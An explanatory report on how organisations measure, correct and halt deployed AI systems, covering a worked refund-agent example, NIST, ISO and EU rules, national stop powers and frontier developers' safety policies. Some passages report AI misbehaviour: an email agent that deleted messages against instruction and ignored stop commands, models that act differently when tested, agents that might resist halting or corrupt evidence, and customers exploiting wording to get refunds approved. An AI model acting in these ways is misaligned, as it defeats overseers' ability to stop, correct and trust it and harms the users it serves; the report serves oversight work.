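# Measuring, correcting and stopping AI systems inside organisations

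## What it means to measure, change and stop a deployed AI system

An organisation can control an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is already in use in three ways. It can measure how the system behaves, change the system when the results are poor, and stop it when a change would come too late. Engineers have long done the same with production lines and websites. This is harder with AI, partly because the behaviour of these systems comes from statistical training instead of rules that a programmer wrote. A growing number of them also send messages, alter records and move money without waiting for anyone.

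### Models, systems, agents and the people who run them

A *model* is the trained core of an AI product, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. An *AI system* is the model together with the software, data, tools, permissions and people it needs to do a job. *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Businesses* (Schneider, Abraham and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction, in which the model makes the decisions and the system adds components such as a user interface and input handling. An organisation can therefore change a system's behaviour a good deal without changing the model, for example by widening the system's permissions. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps, with limited human approval. A tool here is any software that the model can operate, such as a search engine or a payment service.

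The *developer* builds a model or system and the *deployer* puts it to use. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider", a term that also covers a company that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name. One company can be both provider and deployer. When they are separate companies, neither usually has full control. The deployer can switch off its own agent but cannot retrain the model inside it. The developer can retrain the model but seldom sees what a given customer's agent has done.

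*Post-deployment monitoring* is any measurement of an AI system after it has entered at least partial real use, including a trial with one customer in a hundred. This definition follows *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives monitoring a more specific purpose, to compare what happens in the world with what the earlier risk analysis predicted. Monitoring uses data on where a model is integrated and how much people use it, data on use inside particular applications, and reports of incidents and effects.

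### Why tests before release are not enough

The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so AI offers largely statistical guarantees of performance, as Schneider and colleagues write. If an agent decides a certain kind of case wrongly once in a hundred runs, a test that runs the case once will pass 99 times out of 100, but a thousand such cases in real use will still produce about ten errors. Testers can repeat each case many times, but only for the cases they have thought of.

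Real use also differs from the test in unplanned ways. Summer Yue, who directs work at Meta on making AI systems do what people intend, tried an agent called OpenClaw for weeks on a small practice inbox, and it did what she expected. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to suggest deletions but do nothing until she approved. The agent deleted or archived more than 200 emails. The stop commands she typed on her phone had no effect, and she had to run to her computer to end the process. According to TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, the real inbox was so much larger that the software made room by compressing the older part of the conversation, which included her instruction. The article's writer works for a company that sells agent platforms to businesses and has an interest in its conclusion, but the mechanism is still a good example of a fault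 that no test on a small inbox could have exposed.

Some of the newest models can distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review. Good test results from such a model are therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in use than the same results from an older model.

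Finally, earlier test results can become unreliable because of *drift*, a change over time in a system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour. DigitalToday, a Korean news site summarising a report by the American broadcaster CNBC, describes a drinks manufacturer whose AI system did not recognise the new holiday labels on its products and kept ordering more production, until the company had hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Only the labels had changed in this case, but agents may change too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that many of their risks appear only in a particular setting and then shift as the agents adapt to new tasks.

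Tests before release are still useful because they catch failures that are easy to find and provide a baseline, without which later measurements mean little. But they cannot establish how a system will behave once deployed, so NIST's general framework for AI risk calls for testing both before deployment and regularly in operation.

### Three properties and one cycle

A system is *measurable* in use if the organisation can find out, soon enough to act, how it is handling real cases. This requires a log of what the system did, a way to judge whether it was right, and a person or program that reviews the result.

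A system is *correctable* if the organisation can change its behaviour and confirm that the change worked. Staff may rewrite its instructions, narrow its permissions, retrain the model or return to an earlier version, which is called a *rollback*. A *staged release* limits the damage from a bad correction by giving the new version to a small share of users or cases first, and to the rest only if its measured performance is acceptable. Some changes arrive through a *feedback loop*, in which a system's results go on to change the system. An organisation may build one on purpose, for instance by training the model on human reviewers' corrections, or by accident, if an agent treats its own past decisions as precedents and so repeats its mistakes more and more consistently.

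*Interruptibility* means that authorised people can halt a running system in time and leave it in a safe state. According to operations experts in DigitalToday's summary, stopping a system means halting several workflows at once, although the popular term *kill switch* suggests a single button. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) asks that overseers be able to stop both a single action and the whole run. They would also need a record of every sub-process the agent has started or handed to other agents, since otherwise the delegated work carries on. If the halt proves unwarranted, they would need a procedure for resuming safely.

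A *safe state* is a condition in which a halted system does no further harm and the work it was doing can continue by other means. Reaching it can be harder than cutting the power. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* describes a payment request that times out. If the agent retries without checking whether the first payment went through, it may pay the customer twice. Whoever restarts a system that was halted partway through a payment has the same problem.

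Two more terms connect the properties. A *trigger* is a measured value or event, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to act. *Stop authority* is the right, assigned to a named person or body, to order a halt. With these in place the work forms a cycle:

1. Staff or software measure what the system does on real cases.
2. They compare the result with the trigger.
3. If the value has crossed the trigger, the person in charge decides between a change and a halt.
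4. Engineers make the change, or halt the system and bring it to its safe state.
5. Someone who can say no checks the repaired system, on the old tests as well as on the new fault.
6. The organisation restarts the system, preferably on a small share of cases, and goes back to measuring.

### The refund agent

A shop might use an AI agent to approve customer refunds. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the order, applies the returns policy and instructs the payment system, all within seconds. ITWeb uses this sort of agent as an illustration. A real customer-service agent approved refunds against its company's policy, according to DigitalToday's second-hand account of remarks by Suja Viswesan, a vice-president at IBM.

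Some invented figures make the example easier to follow. The agent handles 1,000 claims a day and an average refund is €40. In tests it wrongly approved 1% of claims, which costs €400 a day, and the shop accepts that. Then customers discover a form of words that gets nearly any claim through, and wrong approvals rise to 8%, or €3,200 a day. What the shop loses before the agent halts is roughly

loss = claims per day × share wrongly approved × average refund × (days to detect + days to decide + days to halt).

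Now suppose the shop measures well but has given nobody stop authority. An analyst sees the 8% after one day. She reports it to customer service, which asks the IT department, which asks the supplier, and ten days pass before anyone feels entitled to switch the agent off. The loss is €35,200, and better measurement would have saved very little of it, because nearly all of it came from the time to decide.

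In another shop, every shift leader may stop the agent, but no one has said when they should. Each wrong refund is small and looks like all the others, so the finance department notices only at the end of the month, after wrong refunds have reached €96,000. A nervous shift leader could just as easily halt the agent over three angry emails and leave a thousand customers waiting for their money. If staff had checked 200 claims by hand each day, with a trigger at 3% wrong approvals, an error rate of 8% would almost certainly have set it off on the first day.

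A third shop detects the fault and repairs it within hours. Its engineers tell the agent to refuse any claim if the courier has no scan of the returned parcel. Wrong approvals drop back to 1%, and the team moves on. But some honest customers return their parcels at counters that do not scan, and the agent now refuses all their claims. The shop's metric still looks excellent because it counts wrong approvals but not wrong refusals. The team could have found the problem in an afternoon by rerunning the original test cases, if those included a few honest returns without a scan.

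The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily in small, recoverable amounts. An agent with permission to delete a customer database can do all its damage in one action, so fast detection hardly helps. The check on such actions has to come before they run. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that tool calls and external messages pass through an independent control point that the agent cannot disable or alter. ITWeb makes the same point about refunds, where an instruction to respect a spending limit gives little protection if the payment system will pay out more.

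### Where the ideas come from

Continuous measurement and quick reversal come from software operations. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 software developers were converging on DevOps, which joins development and operation so that automated tests and monitoring continue throughout a program's life. MLOps later applied this to machine learning. In *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) criticise most MLOps frameworks for stopping once a model is running and someone is monitoring its technical metrics. In their own framework, based on interviews and workshops with companies and public agencies, a project must meet preset thresholds before moving from trial to full use. They call these thresholds provisional because only real operation can confirm that the application is worthwhile.

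The idea of a trigger comes from quality management. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control for the Bell telephone companies, began plotting production measurements on charts with preset limits. When a point fell outside the limits, an engineer looked for a cause. Reliability engineers have a similar routine for faults that appear in use, called the failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* applies this routine to AI. A well-known precedent for stop authority is the cord that Toyota workers could pull to halt the assembly line.

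Industrial safety contributed the emergency stop and the lesson that switching a machine off does not always make it safe. For example, an electromagnet on a crane drops its load when the current fails. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies a limit to the analogy with machinery. Machines have traditionally been unable to resist an order to stop, as people can. An AI agent may act against the mechanism meant to halt it, and may corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to halt it.

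"Measure, change and stop" is a convenient summary of all this, not the name of an official standard, and the official texts divide the subject differently. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The EU AI Act has separate terms for post-market monitoring, recall (which includes disabling a system that deployers already have) and withdrawal (which keeps a system from reaching the market). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups observing, assessing and correcting an agent into a single stage of its life cycle. The ten principles for agents in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) include interruptibility, runtime assurance, legibility and human oversight.

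### What each kind of evidence can show

A law or company policy shows what somebody must do or has promised to do. It is not evidence that anybody has done it, and it may omit the details that decide the outcome. The EU AI Act requires deployers to suspend a system, but *The Law of Stop* points out that the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. The shop with the helpless analyst could have a policy that repeats the Act's wording and still lose its €35,200.

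Calculations like the one for the refund agent show what follows from their assumptions, such as which delay costs the most. They don't test whether the 8% figure is realistic.

In a controlled experiment, researchers vary one thing and keep everything else constant, so they can tell what caused a difference. But the result may not hold outside the experiment. An artificial scenario may provoke behaviour that would be rare in an office, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would at work. The sizes of these errors are unknown, so a failure rate measured in a laboratory does not reliably predict the rate in use.

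Incident records show that a kind of failure can happen, and sometimes how. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody counts the systems that ran without trouble. They also contain a disproportionate number of spectacular failures. According to Rao and colleagues, a participant in NIST's workshops complained that the incidents recorded depend heavily on news coverage. Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft told CNBC that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale. These failures are the most likely to be missing from the records, along with successful halts.

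Surveys include organisations that never make the news, but they rely on what people report, and the answers can be hard to interpret. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports on a poll of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by the communications company Sinch, in which 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. Among organisations that claimed fully mature safeguards, the figure was 81%. Sinch's explanation is that firms with better monitoring find failures sooner. That may be right, but the percentages would also fit if firms built their safeguards after a failure, or if the firms with the most safeguards run the most agents.

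A documented case gives the order of events, who decided, and how long it took, which the other sources do not. It cannot show how common such events are, and the company concerned has often written the account itself or given it to a reporter. Some cases also lack basic details. Viswesan's story of the refund agent, as DigitalToday relays it, omits the company's name and the sum it lost.

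## What standards and laws require

Most published guidance on measuring, changing and stopping AI systems is voluntary. An organisation may adopt a standard because its customers expect it or because the advice is useful, but it won't be fined for ignoring parts of it. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, though its strictest duties cover a limited class of systems and do not apply yet. The voluntary texts are more detailed than the laws on some parts of recovering from an emergency, such as what an organisation should check before it restarts a halted system.

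### The NIST framework and playbook

NIST issued version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework describes results that an organisation should reach under four functions and leaves the methods open. *Govern* covers policies, roles and responsibility. *Map* establishes what a system is for and whom it could harm, *measure* assesses and tracks those risks, and *manage* deals with them. An organisation may choose which actions to take under each function, and NIST does not intend them as a checklist.

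Under the Measure function, the organisation monitors the system and its components in production (Measure 2.4). It shows that the system can fail safely, and its safety metrics include how quickly it responds to failures (2.6). If it cannot measure a risk, it records this (1.1). People who did not build the system take part in regular assessments (1.3). Users can report problems and appeal against outcomes, and the metrics include their reports (3.3). Counting appeals would have helped the shop whose repaired refund agent turned away honest customers, because the shop was measuring only wrong approvals. But the framework sets no error rate, sample size or inspection interval, so a shop that checked ten refunds a year could claim to monitor its agent in production.

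Four items under Manage concern what happens after a bad measurement:

- Manage 2.2 calls for mechanisms that sustain the value of a deployed system, which in practice means noticing drift and responding to it.
- Manage 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to, and recover from, a risk that nobody had identified before.
- Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. To supersede a system is to bypass it, for instance by sending refund claims to human staff.
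- Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that also covers appeals, overrides, incident response, recovery, changes and decommissioning.

Manage 2.4 also specifies that responsibilities be assigned and understood, so the shop where no one felt entitled to switch off the agent would fail it. A shop that left the decision to a monthly committee meeting could satisfy the wording and still lose a lot of money between meetings.

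NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the online playbook that accompanies the framework, is more specific. It lists situations in which an organisation may need to deactivate a system, such as when a risk exceeds the organisation's tolerance, a repair is beyond its capacity, or monitoring reveals an approaching danger that staff cannot deal with in time. The monitoring procedures should include the thresholds for these decisions. The playbook also recommends having backup systems, checking how a halt would affect connected systems, and analysing the root cause after each halt. The organisation should preserve material for forensic and legal review and set criteria for putting repaired components back into use. It should retire any component that cannot meet the criteria and keep it for examination. These suggestions cover most of a good stopping procedure, but each organisation still has to set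 its own thresholds and name the people responsible.

NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards. It does not appear to have released the new text by mid-October 2026.

NIST released a narrower document on 16 October with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for developers that train or evaluate very capable agents, though deployers may use them too. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not machines cleverer than people. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term in place of the old one.

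The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes practices for *control incidents*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's controls. Under these practices, operators should have a policy for shutting agents down after unintended activity, after a failure of controls, and when a monitor stops reporting or shows signs of tampering. An operator might therefore shut down an agent just because it can no longer see what the agent is doing. Investigators may need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the environment in which it ran, so the operator should preserve both. Before restarting the agent, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk.

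The definition leaves out many failures that an ordinary deployer is likely to meet. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that if an outsider manipulates an agent with planted instructions, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed. A customer who finds wording that gets an agent to grant undeserved refunds has probably not caused a control incident. NIST may cover such cases elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise NIST's general incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

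### The ISO standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets them.

The section on performance evaluation requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, how, and when. The organisation must also carry out internal audits, and its top management must review the results. When it finds that it has failed to meet a requirement, it must correct the failure, look for the cause, act to prevent a recurrence, and check whether the action worked. A separate control on operation and monitoring covers performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support for the AI system itself.

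An organisation that wants the certificate cannot ignore these requirements, but they concern its procedures, and the standard is much weaker on stopping a system. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez notes that the standard's guidance lists the rollback plan, the ability to turn features off and the human authority to override decisions as matters to consider. None of them obliges the organisation to be able to stop the system, so a company could in principle hold a valid certificate while running an agent that nobody can halt in time.

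ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, is a voluntary technical specification on the controllability of AI systems. It covers whether a controller can observe and change the system's state, how control passes between the system and a person, what resources the transfer uses, and how to test all this. Transfers are difficult because the person taking over needs time to find out what the system has been doing. For example, a clerk who takes over from a halted AI refund agent has to know which payments have already gone out. ISO and IEC publish technical specifications when a subject is not ready for a full international standard.

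### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes most of its duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI that acts as a safety component in products such as machinery. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside this category, but a system the shop buys to rank job applicants would normally be high-risk. The software company would then be the provider and the shop the deployer.

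The software company must design the system for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use (Article 15). The Act sets no minimum figure. If the system keeps learning in use, the company must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs feed into its later inputs. After sale, the company must collect and analyse data on the system's performance, following a written plan (Article 72). The shop must monitor the system according to the instructions (Article 26(5)).

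A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. But if a system continues to learn, the provider can describe certain changes in advance, and those changes do not count as substantial. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it.

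Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. The deployer chooses that person. Suppose the ranking system begins to reject nearly every applicant over fifty. Under Article 26(5), if the shop has reason to consider that using the system according to the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator responsible for products on sale.

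One weakness of this arrangement, according to Perez, is that the provider writes the instructions and the deployer has no independent way to find the risks that remain after following them. The shop sees a ranked list and may notice that older applicants are missing, but it cannot look inside the model for a subtler bias.

Public authorities intervene later. If a system presents a risk, the market surveillance authority can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, and can impose its own measures if the company does too little. For general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and underlie many products, the European Commission may require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But no public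 authority has the power to use the stop button described in Article 14. The reporting deadlines in Article 73 are also long compared with the speed at which an agent can act. A provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two for certain very serious cases.

The duties can also move to a company less able to carry them out. If the shop puts its own name on the ranking system or modifies it substantially, the shop may legally become the provider, while the software company still runs the model. The software company then owes the shop information and reasonable technical access. As Perez observes, the Act aims this help at conformity assessment, so the shop may be responsible for disabling a system it cannot reach.

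None of this binds the shop today. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

### Banks and medical devices

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the quantitative models that banks use to price loans or estimate losses. NIST's playbook lists it as a reference. Banks were to keep monitoring their models and compare predictions with actual outcomes. They were also to validate a model again after any material change, and the validators were to have enough independence, knowledge and influence to challenge the people who had built or used it.

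SR 11-7 also gave control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. Neither the NIST framework nor the AI Act gives the authority to stop a system so clearly to people whose results do not depend on it. Banks were to have a contingency plan in case a supplier stopped supporting a model they had bought. SR 11-7 was guidance, not regulation, but examiners used it when inspecting banks, so it had more force than a voluntary standard usually has. A bank today should work from its regulator's current text.

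The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance before making a significant change to a device, which is awkward for software that improves through retraining. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

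For software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on scans from new hospitals and release the updated version without another application, as long as that version finds at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of test cases. The plan does not permit the manufacturer to add a different disease or release a version that fails the test. Plans are optional, but a manufacturer that relies on one must follow it. Article 43(4) of the AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that continue to learn. The FDA's version is a good model for corrections in general because it sets the test before anyone has seen the result. It covers only changes, and the agency deals with dangerous devices under its separate recall powers.

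### Forty instruments, seven with a binding stop

Perez examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company frameworks whose main purpose is to govern AI. Seven contain a binding provision on stopping AI systems, which he defines as one that gives a public authority the power to order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires systems to be built so that they can be stopped.

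| Law | Who can halt, or order a halt | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseer, deployer and provider; authorities can remove the system from the market | Reason to suspect a risk or a breach |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developer and provider; state agency | A serious incident |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency, by a request that binds unless the recipient has good cause to refuse | Imminent harm to life or body |
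| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation that finds a breach |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Provider; regulators | Illegal content; refusal to make corrections, or serious circumstances |
| China, measures of 2026 on human-like AI services | Provider; regulators | A major security threat; refusal to make corrections, or serious circumstances |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Provider, by revoking a customer's licence | The customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-made content |

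Only the EU Act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The other laws only provide ways to suspend a service, cut off a flow of information or end one customer's right to use the system. In California, for instance, the provider has 96 hours to revoke the customer's licence, and the system continues to run for everyone else.

The seven laws also differ in who judges whether the trigger has been met. In most, either the company decides or an authority must first detect a breach. Perez finds only two risk triggers that are independent of the company: the Korean rule on imminent harm, and a transitional provision in Vietnam that lets a state authority suspend existing systems it considers seriously dangerous.

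None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when operation may resume. Several companies may share control of one agent, for example if a shop operates it, a developer runs the model and a cloud company owns the servers. The EU Act sets out who must notify whom, but does not require anyone to confirm that the agent has stopped running. The Chinese measures of 2026 require a provider to store the relevant records when it limits or stops a service because of a major security threat. The NIST playbook and the October practices go further on evidence and restart, but they are voluntary.

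The figure of seven out of forty depends partly on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and none of them requires the operator to end a conversation. If they counted as one instrument, the proportion would rise from 17.5% to 25%. The seven include provisions not yet in force and Korea's power to make a company stop a violation, which may not involve stopping the system. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so a regulator may have more power over a particular system than his table suggests. Governments can also use unrelated laws, as in June 2026, when an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users.

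The counting makes little difference to the gaps in coordination and restart, and none to the position in the United States, where recent laws on the most capable models focus on reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Perez points out that neither law gives whoever receives the report any power to interrupt the model.

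### Proposals for a binding power to stop

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who led the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Their argument is a reason to make some of the voluntary advice compulsory, but it does not settle who should have the power to order that a system be stopped.

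The AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security intervene in AI systems that are already running. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with one cosponsor, and it was referred to a subcommittee. It had not become law by early October. The bill covers developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue. They would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, end a user's access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. After a defined kind of incident, the Secretary could order proportionate measures, and the developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data. According to *The Law of Stop*, this is the first American proposal to give a public authority the power to intervene in a running AI system.

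Two Californian bills on stopping AI systems failed to become law. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any versions of it under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would do so, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the PAUSE Act of 2026, if a user gave a companion chatbot two credible signs of a crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stay silent until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, so the decision would have stayed inside the company.

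The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, recommends internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary and has no provision for halting a system.

A small deployer such as the shop would have no duties under the AI Kill Switch Act, but an order to its supplier could still affect it. If the developer stopped the model from answering, every agent that relied on the model would lose it at the same moment, including any partway through issuing a refund. The bill does not specify the order in which a developer should apply the four measures, so it does not guarantee that those agents would finish or cancel their work before the model stopped answering.

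## How companies write these duties into their own policies

A company with a duty to monitor its AI systems and suspend them when they become dangerous has to write down, for each system, which number employees should look at and whom they should call. Deployers need something shorter and more specific than the long documents that the developers of the most capable models have published on the subject. Those documents deal with catastrophes and would hardly help a shop with a misbehaving refund agent.

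### From a duty to a procedure

Companies usually start with an inventory of all their AI systems, including AI features inside purchased software. Each entry records what the system is for, who supplies the model, which data and tools it can reach, and whom it affects. Inventories tend to be incomplete because employees also use unapproved tools. Burnham reports in *Balance AI innovation and risk with 'minimum viable governance'* that overly strict rules encourage this, since staff work around them.

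The company then sorts its systems into risk tiers, which determine how much of the procedure applies to each. A tool that suggests meeting times may need only a line in the inventory. The shop's refund agent needs daily checks because it moves money. Its applicant-ranking system needs daily checks and a legal review. The tier should depend on what a system is permitted to do as well as its purpose. If the refund agent gains the power to change customers' bank details, it should move to a higher tier that day.

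Every system has an owner, a named employee with the authority and budget to change it. A committee is a poor owner because nobody can reach it at night. The owner has to get each new version through a *release gate*, where work stops until someone confirms that the version meets stated conditions. For the refund agent, these conditions might include passing the old test cases and rehearsing the halt. The gate should also apply when the supplier updates the model or staff rewrite the agent's instructions.

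For systems in the higher tiers, the policy also sets triggers and names who can stop the system. Incident instructions cover the first hour after a halt: which logs to save, which unfinished jobs to look for, and when to call the supplier, the lawyers or a regulator. The board receives a regular report. A useful report includes how often triggers fired, how long each halt took and how many exceptions managers granted, since frequent exceptions may make a strict policy weaker than a mild one applied without any.

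AI suppliers also set conditions for their customers. Anthropic revised its usage policy in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that customers who use its Claude models for high-risk purposes in health, law or finance must now have a person with authority to review and change the models' recommendations.

### A complete entry for the refund agent

The shop's entry might look like the one below, which uses the same invented figures as before: 1,000 claims a day, an average refund of €40 and a normal rate of 1% wrong approvals.

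| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Metric | Wrong approvals and wrong refusals in a random sample of 200 of the previous day's claims; staff finish checking by 10:00 |
| Trigger | Six or more errors of either kind (3%), no result by 10:00, or gaps in the agent's logs |
| Who decides | The shift leader must halt the agent when a trigger fires, and may halt it earlier on suspicion |
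| Deadline | 11:00; after that the payment system automatically cuts the agent's spending limit to zero |
| Fallback | Four clerks decide claims by hand, and customers receive a date for their answer |
| First steps | Save the logs, list unfinished refunds, inform the supplier |
| Condition for restart | Either a second sample shows a false alarm, or engineers have found the cause and the repaired agent passes the old and new tests. The finance risk manager must agree in writing. After a repair, the agent handles 100 claims a day for three days and staff check them all |

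Suppose customers discover the wording at midnight, wrong approvals jump to 8%, and claims arrive evenly around the clock. Staff finish checking the first day's sample at 10:00 the next morning, and the agent is stopped by 11:00. Over those 35 hours the shop loses about €4,700, compared with €35,200 when nobody felt entitled to act.

The entry also has drawbacks. An agent with the normal error rate will produce six or more wrong approvals in a sample on about 1.6% of days, so the shop should expect a false alarm roughly every two months. The entry therefore allows a quick restart after a clean second sample. Falling back on clerks is a bigger problem. If a clerk needs four minutes per claim, four clerks can decide about 450 a day, and the queue grows by 550. By the third day, a new claimant faces a wait of more than three days. Managers will then want to restart the agent whether or not it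 is ready, so the shop needs to know in advance where it can find more clerks or which small claims it will pay without review.

The shift leader can stop the agent, but only the finance risk manager, whose results do not depend on fast refunds, can decide to restart it. A mistaken restart repeats the original loss, which is more serious than irritating some customers with a mistaken halt.

### The US government as a deployer

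The White House budget office published the American federal government's rules for its own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Agencies compile an annual inventory of their AI uses and publish most of it. The memorandum has one special tier, *high-impact* AI, for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. National security systems are exempt.

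For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in operation, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal. Someone who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must stop it safely.

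This last rule is stricter than most corporate policies because missing paperwork is enough to end a use, even if nobody has shown harm. But each agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, can waive individual requirements. The memorandum also sets no error rates or deadlines for a halt, so an agency would still have to write something like the refund entry for each system.

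### What the frontier developers measure and who decides

Developers of the most capable models, known as *frontier* models, use their frameworks mainly to decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. The main texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, now version 3.4), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025).

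| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, commit sabotage, or automate research | Biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, at "High" and "Critical" levels | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
| How often | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for markedly riskier models | Before releases that could reach a new level | Regular early-warning tests |
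| What requires a pause or restriction | Certain thresholds, depending on what competitors do | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Reaching a critical level: no general release without an approved safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | A corporate governance body |
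| Who changes the policy | The board, in consultation with a separate trust | The company | The company |

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, because such a model might do harm before any customer sees it.

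Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is probably the cause and progress is likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind models by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

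No test can directly measure whether this threshold has been met, because that requires an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI. Anthropic rewrote the definition in April and again in July 2026, and concedes in the changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. According to a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But when a threshold depends on a company's expectations, outsiders have little chance of checking whether the company was too late in declaring that it had met the threshold.

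Anthropic's latest measure is easier to check. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes a trial rule that bars staff for 14 days from using a newly trained model for research on its successor's capabilities. Anyone with access to the logs could tell whether Anthropic had followed it.

### What Anthropic removed from its pledge to pause

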